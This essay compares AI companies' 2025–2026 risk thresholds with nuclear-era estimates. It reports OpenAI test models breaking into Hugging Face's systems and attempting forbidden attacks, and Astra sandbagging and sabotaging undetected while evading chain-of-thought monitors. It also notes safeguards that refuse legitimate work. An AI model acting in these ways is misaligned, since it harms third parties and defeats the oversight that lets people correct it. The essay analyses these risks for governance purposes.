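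Like the 28-tonne lorry on the bridge, Anthropic's July models were so close to the threshold that even a small error could change the decision. Anthropic's public August report said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

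Outsiders can do little to reduce the uncertainty. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

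## What AI developers did when a threshold might have been crossed

AI developers usually have to act before the evidence is clear. On five occasions since 2019, OpenAI or Anthropic responded to a danger that its staff suspected, expected or had only just confirmed. In most of these cases, the company released the model with added safeguards. The longest delay was in 2019, over a danger that turned out to be the smallest of the five.

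### GPT-2, the early alarm

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs, but withheld the full version. No developer had a safety framework yet, so OpenAI had no threshold to apply. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, and its main evidence was the fluency of the text. OpenAI released a small version that month, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, watching for misuse between releases.

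The delay kept outside researchers from studying the full model for nine months, but it did little to stop others from building a similar one. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, released a copy of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. When OpenAI released its own full model, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

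The alarm over GPT-2 was excessive, and much more capable models soon followed. People did later use language models to produce spam and propaganda in bulk, so the danger was real, but OpenAI had set the threshold for it too low, just as Frisch and Peierls had underestimated the critical mass. The decision to withhold the model is easier to defend than the estimate, because OpenAI could release it later but could not recall it once thousands of people had downloaded it. The more lasting harm was to OpenAI's credibility. Critics accused it of seeking publicity, and a company will find it harder to persuade people of a danger after raising a false alarm.

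### Two precautions in 2025

By 2025 both companies had safety frameworks. Anthropic's framework required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic applied these safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model had reached the threshold, but it could not rule this out, as it had for earlier models. In a small trial, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those using only the internet.

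Anthropic added filters that block certain questions about such weapons. It also tightened the protection of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. The filters use extra computation and occasionally refuse harmless requests. Anthropic's research that January had found that one version needed about 24 per cent more computation and refused an extra 0.4 per cent of ordinary traffic. The company argued that starting early would let it improve the safeguards before it needed them.

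OpenAI made much the same decision two months later for ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the product as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the product had reached that level. The company had set out its plans for stronger safeguards and wider testing in June 2025, as its models approached the threshold, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

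Later evidence has not settled whether either model had crossed its threshold. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models was too small to show whether they helped novices. Both companies may have acted too early, though probably not by much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company was preparing for the next biology threshold, "Critical", which concerns help for experts pursuing new pathogens. Introducing a safeguard a year early wastes little if the company will need it anyway.

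Both companies had reversed the usual burden of proof, adding safeguards because they could not show that the model was safe without them. This is a good rule when the safeguard is a filter. It would be much more restrictive if the response were to stop training, because danger becomes harder to rule out as models improve, and a company that followed the rule strictly might never train another model.

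### Astra and the "Critical" cyber rating

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and another was an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to isolate its training systems and expand monitoring.

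GPT-5.6 Sol was only at the High level for cybersecurity, so OpenAI's framework did not require safeguards during its development. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. The threshold for requiring safeguards during development was therefore too high for this danger, because a model below it could already attack another company from inside a test.

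Soon afterwards, on the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a stronger model that had no part in the break-in. It announced this the next day. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training and tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the company as slowing the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

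On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating. In supervised tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and an operating system and had turned them into working attacks without expert guidance. Astra took 29 hours to first succeed against the browser, on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. But Irregular, the outside evaluator, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition requires hardened targets, so the evidence in September was strong but not conclusive. The British institute's tests in December supported the rating.

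The rating may have helped OpenAI by advertising how capable Astra was, but it also brought delays and extra computing, so it is unlikely to have been mere publicity. OpenAI held back a large training run until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller ones in September. One part of its testing for ways around the safeguards used about 200,000 hours of processor time, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the "significant compute cost" of monitoring Astra after release.

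The safeguards also burdened customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that they might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. People who defend computer systems often need to prove that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of such tasks under its normal safeguards, and 92 per cent for users in a programme for vetted defenders. A small firm outside the programme gets almost none of this help, though its attackers may get it from another model.

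OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level. This was fast for a model that required new safeguards. One of those safeguards, monitoring the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting), has a known weakness. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected.

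Simulated tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in also gave reassuring evidence. Astra never attempted a forbidden attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 56 per cent of the time. However, OpenAI had focused Astra's training on respecting such limits, and six days after release it added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability. The release depended heavily on Astra behaving well, because the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour had become less dependable.

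### Anthropic's forecast of its own acceleration

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress concerns the company's research as a whole, so testing a single model cannot show whether Anthropic has met it. Under the policy in force since July 2026, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI doing research and not from, say, more computing power.

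METR did the most thorough outside check. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time, and conducted about fifteen interviews. They compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 with how fast they improved from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the results.

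| METR's estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate including other developers' models | 1.4 |

The threshold of 2 lies inside the confidence interval, so these data do not establish whether Anthropic has crossed it. The comparison is also inexact because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the policy concerns overall capabilities. METR's baseline also includes months when AI may already have been speeding up research, in which case the true acceleration is larger than the table shows. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

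Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra also argued that a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. Models improve because developers use more computation and find better methods. If the two contributed equally in the past and computation keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so more research work alone brings diminishing returns. If work and experiments matter equally, it takes nine times as much work to find improvements three times as fast.

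Cotra estimates that AI must speed up research itself by four to nine times to double overall progress, and perhaps by ten times today, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The match is weaker support than it looks, because the calculation depends on rough assumptions and, as METR noted in May, people's survey answers about their own productivity are unreliable. Even with these doubts, doubling overall progress requires AI to much more than double the speed of research.

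In an early November version of its prospectus, the document it must file to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in its assessment of the new Claude Mythos 5.2, it said that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it amended the prospectus to say that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research.

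Acting on a forecast makes sense for this danger because measuring a rate of progress takes months of data, and by the time a doubling is certain, the company may be well past it. Frisch and Peierls also asked the government to act before anyone had evidence of a German bomb. But outsiders cannot test a company's forecast, and the company has wide freedom to decide when it has made one.

Anthropic may well have used that freedom to wait. In August it privately estimated that the acceleration was already just below 2, though Brinsa reports that the company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low. The policy already counted expected acceleration at that time, and Anthropic had good reason to expect a full doubling because it was close to one and was about to use better models for its research. Unless it had grounds to think the acceleration would stall, Anthropic probably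 met its own threshold about three months before it announced that it had.

### Whether anyone slowed down

OpenAI slowed down for several weeks in 2026, first because of the break-in and then because of Astra's possible rating. Both delays gave it time to strengthen its safeguards, but it kept developing models with these abilities. On 5 November it introduced a specialised model for security teams, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents as a major advance in finding and fixing flaws. This can be a reasonable response, since defenders need good tools before attackers get them, but it also means that OpenAI was selling a model built for the same kind of work two months after it first confirmed a Critical rating.

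Anthropic's position is more awkward because its threshold marks a danger but is also a business goal, so investors would see crossing it as a success. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October prospectus as making the automation of AI research central to the company's plans. In his account, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not automate this research.

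Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry in September to slow down. Mowshowitz concludes that the company will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow its research only if other developers do too. The reasoning is that a company that stops alone gives the lead to less careful rivals. That argument is serious and may be correct, but every leading company can make it, and if they all act on it, none will slow down, however many thresholds they cross.

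A threshold that requires only better safeguards partly avoids the problem, because a company can add filters and monitoring without losing much of its lead. Companies had not agreed to anything that would stop them for long, which helps explain why they followed their frameworks in 2025 and mostly did so in 2026.

### Thresholds that moved

OpenAI used the same written definition of Critical on 7 August and 1 September, so it did not change the wording as Astra came close to the threshold. It did replace some tests, including two in biology in which it had found flaws, such as a variable name that gave away part of an answer. Astra scored 0 and 11 per cent on these two tests, against pass marks of 30 and 90 per cent that OpenAI had based partly on a survey of experts. Because Astra was far below both marks, dropping the tests did not free OpenAI from any obligation.

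OpenAI had made larger revisions to its framework earlier. The first version, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025, three months before ChatGPT agent, OpenAI replaced this rule with a judgement about whether the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to make sure it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

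Anthropic relaxed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The revised standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with access to the systems that handle the model's weights. Anthropic did strengthen its security that month, and it met the revised standard.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up a more important commitment, which was not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping training while competitors pressed ahead would not help anyone. The company promised regular risk reports instead, which made METR's reviews possible and so gave the public some information.

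The threshold for accelerated research also changed. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic compared progress with the average rate from 2018 to 2024. The July 2026 policy uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Replacing an average with a maximum probably makes the threshold harder to reach, though Anthropic did reach it.

Some revisions were bound to be necessary because the first frameworks set rules for models that nobody had seen. A company that refused to correct them would be following rules it knew to be bad. But the relaxations mostly came when the old rules were about to become burdensome, and the companies that benefited approved the changes themselves. Companies could reduce the suspicion of self-interest by applying a relaxed rule only to models whose training begins after the change. Under that policy, Anthropic would have had to judge Claude Opus 4 by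 the older security standard or explain publicly why it could not meet that standard.

### What the companies withhold

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence from the November assessment, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Anthropic has good reason to withhold some of this. A rival who learned where AI had sped up Anthropic's research most would know where to put its own effort, much as a German physicist would have gained from knowing that British physicists had found an encouraging answer. If faster AI research is dangerous, publishing instructions for it increases the danger. OpenAI has a different but equally sensible reason for publishing only a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards, since the full version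 could help people get around them.

But the redactions also protect Anthropic from criticism. The company was preparing to sell shares when it decided what the public could read about its most serious risk. Readers can see METR's conclusion that progress has roughly doubled, but they cannot check the best evidence for it. Cotra notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI. In wartime, the evidence for a policy was kept secret along with the method, so nobody independent could question the policy.

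METR's access is a partial solution, and is close to the independent review that the Manhattan Project never had. Its staff saw the private evidence, and they had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether their findings depended on it. They also published a less favourable conclusion about the July models than Anthropic did in its August report.

The arrangement still leaves Anthropic in control. Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That figure would have done little to help a rival build better models, so the argument about accelerating competitors does not seem to justify leaving it out. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A regulator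 with a legal right to the evidence would not face that risk. One member of METR's team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Companies can also withhold the models themselves. The public might never have heard of OpenAI's unnamed model if it had not taken part in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI also used Astra internally before releasing it. It made Astra models pass an alignment test before any internal use, and restricted them for an initial period before letting more of its staff use them as coding agents. These checks are sensible, but the company sets them itself, and outsiders cannot easily tell how well they work.

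A model can do harm without being released, as that break-in showed. Withholding a model from the public prevents customers from misusing it, but doesn't stop it from escaping a test or being stolen. Withholding it also denies outside researchers the chance to find its faults. The company can still use the model to speed up its own research, which is the danger Anthropic's November threshold was meant to mark.

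## When a wrong estimate still justifies action, and where AI differs from 1940

Frisch and Peierls's estimate was too low by a factor of 77, but the British government was right to investigate it. Two rules help explain why, and both apply to AI thresholds. Under the first, decision-makers consider where an error falls. Under the second, they weigh the chance of harm against the burden of preventing it.

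### Which side of the boundary

A wrong estimate leads to the same yes-or-no decision as the true value if both lie on the same side of the decision boundary. For the decision to pursue a bomb, the boundary was the most uranium-235 a country could produce during the war and deliver by air. Nobody calculated it in 1940, but the British plans of 1941 give a rough idea of it.

The MAUD Committee expected the apparatus around its 11 kilograms of uranium to weigh no more than a ton, which a bomber of the time could carry. An extra 35 kilograms would have mattered little to the aircraft, but three tonnes of uranium and the larger apparatus it required would probably have been too heavy. Production set a tighter limit, because the proposed plant would make only about a kilogram a day.

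| Uranium-235 | Where the figure comes from | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 kg | Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | Less than a day |
| 11 kg | MAUD Committee, 1941 | 11 days |
| 46 kg | Modern value for a bare sphere | Six and a half weeks |
| 3.2 tonnes | Seventy times the modern value | Nearly nine years |

At that rate, 300 kilograms would have taken ten months and a tonne nearly three years. The critical mass at which the decision would have changed was therefore probably a few hundred kilograms, well above the true figure of 46. The estimates of 0.6 and 11 kilograms were both far too low, but they supported the same decision as the true figure, which is why the MAUD Committee could be right that its error would not overturn its conclusions.

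An equally large error in the other direction would probably have ended the project. Suppose physicists had told the government that a bomb needed about three tonnes of uranium-235. A plant ten times the planned size would have shortened the wait, but it would still have taken most of a year to supply one bomb, and it would have cost about £50 million even at the committee's optimistic prices. Officials would have had good reason to spend the money on aircraft instead, even though the bomb would have worked.

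The boundary also depended on the price of separation, which the British got wrong too. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that the cost of a bomb was the product of two uncertain numbers, the critical mass and the work needed to separate a given amount of uranium. Ord calculates that operating the plants cost the Americans about 70 times as much per bomb as the MAUD Committee had estimated. The American bomb used five or six times as much uranium as the committee had expected, so its estimate of the price per kilogram must have been 12 to 14 times too low. Either error alone might have been harmless, but together they meant that Britain could not afford the bomb.

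This rule is easy to apply in hindsight, but nobody knows the true value before a decision, so the best substitute is an honest range. Compton's range of 2 to 100 kilograms lay entirely below the boundary, so his readers did not need to know where in that range the true value fell. An AI developer could similarly state how wrong its test results would have to be to change its decision. If a small error would be enough, the developer needs a better test or a decision it can easily reverse.

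### Probability, loss and cost

A range often extends across the boundary, and then the decision depends on how likely the danger is. The second rule is to act when

probability of harm × size of the loss × share of the loss averted > cost of acting.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company is about to release an AI model with a 2 per cent chance of being above the danger threshold. If it is above the threshold, it will cause a disaster costing £10 billion. A filter would avert a quarter of that loss. On average the filter is worth 2 per cent of £2.5 billion, or £50 million, so the company should install it if it costs £20 million. If the only way to avert the same share were to delay the release at a cost of £200 million, the company should not delay.

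The threshold estimate affects the calculation by changing the probability of disaster. If the company's estimate is much too low, the real probability might be 77 times smaller than it thinks. The filter would then be worth only about £650,000, and the company would have wasted most of its £20 million. But if the filter had cost £20,000, it would still have been worth buying despite an error of that size.

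A cheap test can make an expensive precaution worthwhile. Suppose a £5 million test would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. In 98 cases out of 100, the company pays for the test and releases the model. In the other two, it also spends £200 million on the delay and averts £2.5 billion of losses. On average, the company gains £41 million, whereas delaying without the test would lose it £150 million.

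Real tests make mistakes. If this one missed half of all dangerous models and raised a false alarm for 5 per cent of safe ones, the average gain would fall to about £8 million. If it raised a false alarm for 10 per cent of safe models, the company would do slightly better without the test, because even a modest rate of false alarms causes many needless delays when most models are safe.

The first stage of the atomic programme cost far less than what followed. By Ord's figures, the United States spent $15 million in the three years before it made a major commitment and about $1.8 billion in the three years after. Doubts that would have ruled out spending on the second stage did not justify skipping the first.

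The probability and the loss in the rule are usually guesses, and multiplying them can make the result look more exact than it is. It helps to calculate instead how likely the harm must be to justify the action. In the example, that threshold is 0.8 per cent for the filter and 8 per cent for the delay. People who disagree about whether the chance is 2 or 5 per cent can still agree to install the filter and not to delay.

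A more serious objection is that a large enough loss seems to justify anything. If the disaster is human extinction, the rule appears to support both stopping AI development and racing ahead so that a careful developer builds advanced AI first, but it cannot support both. Anyone applying the rule also has to count the dangers that acting would create, which people in a hurry tend to leave out. For the atomic programme, that meant counting the risks of a world with nuclear weapons, which nobody in 1940 could have quantified.

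It is also easy to overlook how much of the harm an action would avert. OpenAI could avert only a small part of any harm by withholding GPT-2, since two recent graduates were able to build a copy.

### When nobody can hold back alone

Britain could investigate uranium on its own. AI thresholds often work only if several companies or countries respect them, and each would prefer that the others bear the burden. Economists have studied this problem in experiments modeled on climate change, in which a group must pay enough to avoid a catastrophe without knowing exactly how much is enough.

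Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, divided 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, the first ten at 10 cents each and the rest at a euro each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

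The average threshold was always 150 chips, and only the uncertainty around it varied. In the uncertain versions, a computer picked the threshold at random from the stated range after the students had bought their chips. Ten groups played each version.

| Threshold | Groups that avoided the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 for certain, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
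| 140–160 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | None for certain, and one had a 7% chance | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second version and the third, as Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted. Each extra expensive chip cost a student €1 and returned 5 cents, for a net cost of 95 cents. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of 10 chips, one more chip cut the chance of losing €15 by a tenth, which was worth €1.50. In a range of 20 chips, it was worth only 75 cents. A selfish student would therefore stop paying once the range was wider than about 16 chips, even though the group would do better if everyone paid.

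If AI developers behave like these students, better tests could make threshold estimates much more precise without improving cooperation. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 helped nobody avoid the loss, and most of the improvement came from narrowing it from 20 to 10. But the dividing line also depends on the size of the loss. By the same formula, a loss of €150 would have moved it to about 158 chips, wider than any range in the experiment. Developers convinced that a disaster would ruin them too might therefore hold back even if they were very uncertain where the danger began.

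Unlike AI developers, the students knew the odds. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) notes that earlier experiments on uncertain thresholds had all used known probabilities. It also reports that the less certain people are about the size of a shared resource, the more they tend to overestimate it and take too much. Developers who are unsure where the danger begins might likewise overestimate how much further they can safely go.

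A warning may also come too late. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play an online game in groups of five. Each player started with 40 tokens and could contribute some in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90 per cent of what they had left. Every group reached a threshold of exactly 100 tokens, but only 64 per cent reached one of exactly 150. When the players knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, 28 per cent of groups contributed 150.

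Some groups began with a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens and learned halfway through that it was higher than they had expected. They then contributed much more, but usually not enough to reach 150 tokens. Of the groups told that the threshold lay between 135 and 165, 28 per cent reached 150, compared with 36 per cent of those told that it lay between 145 and 155. Neither rate was significantly better than that of groups that had faced the high, uncertain threshold from the start. Players' pledges after the midpoint predicted their contributions, but their first pledges did not. This is a reason for AI companies to renew their commitments whenever the evidence changes.

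Both experiments involved small sums and no way of enforcing a promise. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when a threshold is very uncertain, countries need some means of enforcement, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. A law can also set a threshold that is certain. Nobody knows at how many operations a model becomes dangerous, but every company in Europe knows that the legal threshold is 10²⁵ and that its competitors there face the same duties. Such a threshold can help companies cooperate even if it is inaccurate, unless it is so high that they all reach the danger before the rules apply. It does little about competitors in countries without such a law.

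### Where the comparison with uranium fails

The critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is 46 kilograms, as it was in 1940. Every good measurement brought physicists closer to that value, and by 1945 they had largely settled it. The amount of computation needed for a dangerous AI model changes as methods improve, and the decision boundary can move too. Anyone who uses the first rule for AI must therefore reapply it each year.

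Measurement also cannot settle every question about an AI threshold. A test may show that a model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task from 5 to 8 per cent. People who agree on that result can still disagree about whether the help is "significant", because the answer depends on how much risk they are prepared to accept. Frisch and Peierls did not face this problem, because physics defines a critical mass as the smallest mass that can sustain a chain reaction.

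In 1940, a low critical mass was a reason to build the weapon, while a model that reaches an AI threshold is usually supposed to face stronger safeguards or a delay. If Britain had overestimated uranium the way OpenAI overestimated GPT-2, it would have lost money on a useless factory. OpenAI's mistake delayed a harmless program by nine months. A false alarm about AI is therefore often easier to correct, as long as the response is only to wait.

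Ord finds that people working on AI disagree about what counts as a cautious estimate, much as Fermi and Szilard did in 1939. At a 2015 AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, AI researchers said the conservative assumption was slow progress, while safety experts said it was fast progress.

In 1940 no single estimate of the critical mass was a cautious assumption for every purpose. Assuming a pound was cautious when judging the German threat, because it made a German bomb seem close, but reckless when setting the British budget, because it made the factory seem cheap. A single AI forecast can also support opposite policies. A government that thinks dangerous models are a year away has a reason to restrain its own companies, but if it is more afraid of a rival's companies, it has a reason to hurry its own along.

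The Americans knew almost nothing about the German atomic project, and their fear of it nearly led them into a second weapons programme. After the first American reactor worked, in late 1942, scientists began to worry that Germany might have had one for years and might use its radioactive products to poison food. According to Ord, some of the leading physicists were frightened enough to start theoretical work on such a weapon themselves. They stopped after further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try it.

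More information would not always have slowed the race. Ord thinks that some scientists might have left the American project if they had known that Germany gave up in 1942, but that Germany would very likely have expanded its work if it had known about the Americans. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes a model in which the safest race is one with a clear leader, who has time to work on safety. That may be so, but the argument will appeal to every leader, who can use it to justify speeding up as easily as slowing down.

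A closer parallel with AI thresholds comes from the summer of 1942. The physicist Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything previously known on Earth, and wondered whether it might set off a reaction in the air or the sea that would spread around the world. The scientists were asking whether it was safe to go on, as AI developers do, and they could not have corrected a mistake afterwards. Their calculations convinced them that such a reaction could not happen, and they were right.

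Ord is still dissatisfied with how they reached that answer. Secrecy prevented any outside review, and the scientists wanted their country to have the bomb. In 1954 scientists at Los Alamos expected a test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 5 million tons of TNT. It released three times as much and contaminated a far larger area than they had planned for. That error in a safety calculation did more direct harm than the memorandum's estimate, which was wrong by a factor of 77. Ord suggests that the project should have had a second team repeat the 1942 analysis independently and another team make the strongest case for stopping. AI companies could do both without revealing anything to competitors.

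Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, list further differences between the early nuclear age and AI. Private companies do most of the work on AI, whereas governments funded and controlled nuclear technology. The danger of a nuclear weapon is easy to see, but AI accidents are subtler and can sound far-fetched. Countries can detect one another's nuclear tests, but an AI system's abilities are hard to verify from outside. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its strength. AI has no obvious point beyond which improvement stops being useful, so a race for better AI has no natural end.

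They also wrote that AI was much more open than nuclear technology. That difference has shrunk because the leading companies now keep their strongest models and some of their safety evidence to themselves.

### The missile gap

People remember the Frisch–Peierls memorandum because the bomb worked. If the bomb had failed, the memorandum's confident claims about a pound of uranium would interest mainly specialists, and few people would cite them as a reason to act on uncertain evidence. We cannot learn from one famous success how often warnings of this kind are right.

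In the late 1950s, the United States acted on a warning that was badly wrong. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to America, and in October it launched the first satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and politicians began to speak of a "missile gap". According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the CIA projected late that year that the Soviet Union would have 100 ICBMs by 1960, and the Air Force projected 500. The Soviet Union had deployed two by the end of 1960.

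The estimates fell slowly. In 1960 the Air Force still expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50, according to the former CIA analysts Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. In September 1961 American intelligence reduced its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, in a paper reprinted as the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The true number was four, according to Day in *Of myths and missiles*.

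The Air Force's figure for 1961 was therefore about 50 times too high, an error nearly as large as the memorandum's. Unlike the memorandum's error, this one undermined the case for acting, which depended on the Soviet Union being ahead. The Arms Control Association reports that the United States never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap. Washington had already responded to the Soviet launches by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at the same time. The United States might have wanted some of those weapons anyway, but it rushed to build them in the mistaken belief that it was behind.

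The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis, but that its cause was the impression the Soviet launches made on officials and the public. Agencies tend to defend their own estimates, but this defence is at least partly fair, because others also had reasons to believe in the gap. A large Soviet threat could bring the Air Force money and John F. Kennedy votes. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

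Analysts also confused what the Soviet Union could do with what it would do. The Arms Control Association explains that the early projections gave the number of missiles Soviet factories could produce, and that the Defense Department did not begin to estimate how many they probably would produce until January 1960. People can easily make the same mistake with claims about AI rivals. "China could train such a model within a year" may be true even if nobody in China plans to.

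Spy satellites finally settled the question. This was difficult because finding no missiles at one site did not rule out missiles elsewhere in an enormous country. President Eisenhower approved the satellite programme in February 1958, and in August 1960 its first fully successful mission brought back more usable photographs than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union. He had stopped the U-2 flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. The satellites were an excellent check, but much of the spending they could have prevented had already begun. AI has no equivalent check yet, because satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what the models inside can do.

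The missile gap is famous for being wrong. Because it and the memorandum are both famous cases, comparing them can't show how often alarms are false. Far fewer people have heard of the fear of German radioactive poison, which scientists examined and dropped. To find out how reliable such warnings are, a historian would also have to collect the forgotten ones, including warnings of dangers that never arrived because someone took precautions. Nobody seems to have done this for new technologies. Until someone does, the probability in the second rule has to come from evidence about the danger in question, not from the record of earlier alarms.

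### What others have drawn from nuclear history

Several researchers have searched the history of the atomic bomb for advice about AI. Ord judges that racing Germany to build the bomb was reasonable at the time, although it somewhat raised the chance of a German bomb. Critics of the atomic race see it as a damaging misunderstanding. Ord's most useful advice for people who set thresholds is to check important assumptions more than once. The American project assumed for two years that a bomb would use slow neutrons. The mistake was easy to correct, but nobody rechecked the assumption until the British explained why such a bomb would not work.

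Ord also uses the German rejection of graphite as an example of a mistake that a second measurement would have caught. Research published two years later found that German graphite really was too impure, so the example no longer works. Taking a second measurement is still good advice, but historians are still revising their account of this episode, so lessons drawn from it may need revising too.

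Ord also draws a lesson about timing from the leaks to the Soviet Union, which obtained important ideas from the American and British projects within about two months to two years. If AI secrets leak as fast, a company cannot plan to reach a dangerous level first and then use its lead to work out the safeguards, so it has to develop them alongside the model. This lesson does not rest on the nuclear comparison alone, because it is also consistent with what AI developers have found about how long safeguards take to prepare.

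Katja Grace studied whether Leo Szilard, who foresaw the bomb years before anyone could build one, reduced the danger. *New report* (2015), from MIRI, the AI safety group that published her study, summarises the findings. Several of Szilard's predictions were right, and his secrecy campaign probably slowed the German project on balance. But this may have made little difference, because Germany was far behind for other reasons. His secret patent on the chain reaction didn't keep the idea hidden or interest the military. The letter that he and Albert Einstein sent to Roosevelt in 1939 led to a government committee, which does not appear to have caused the programme's later expansion.

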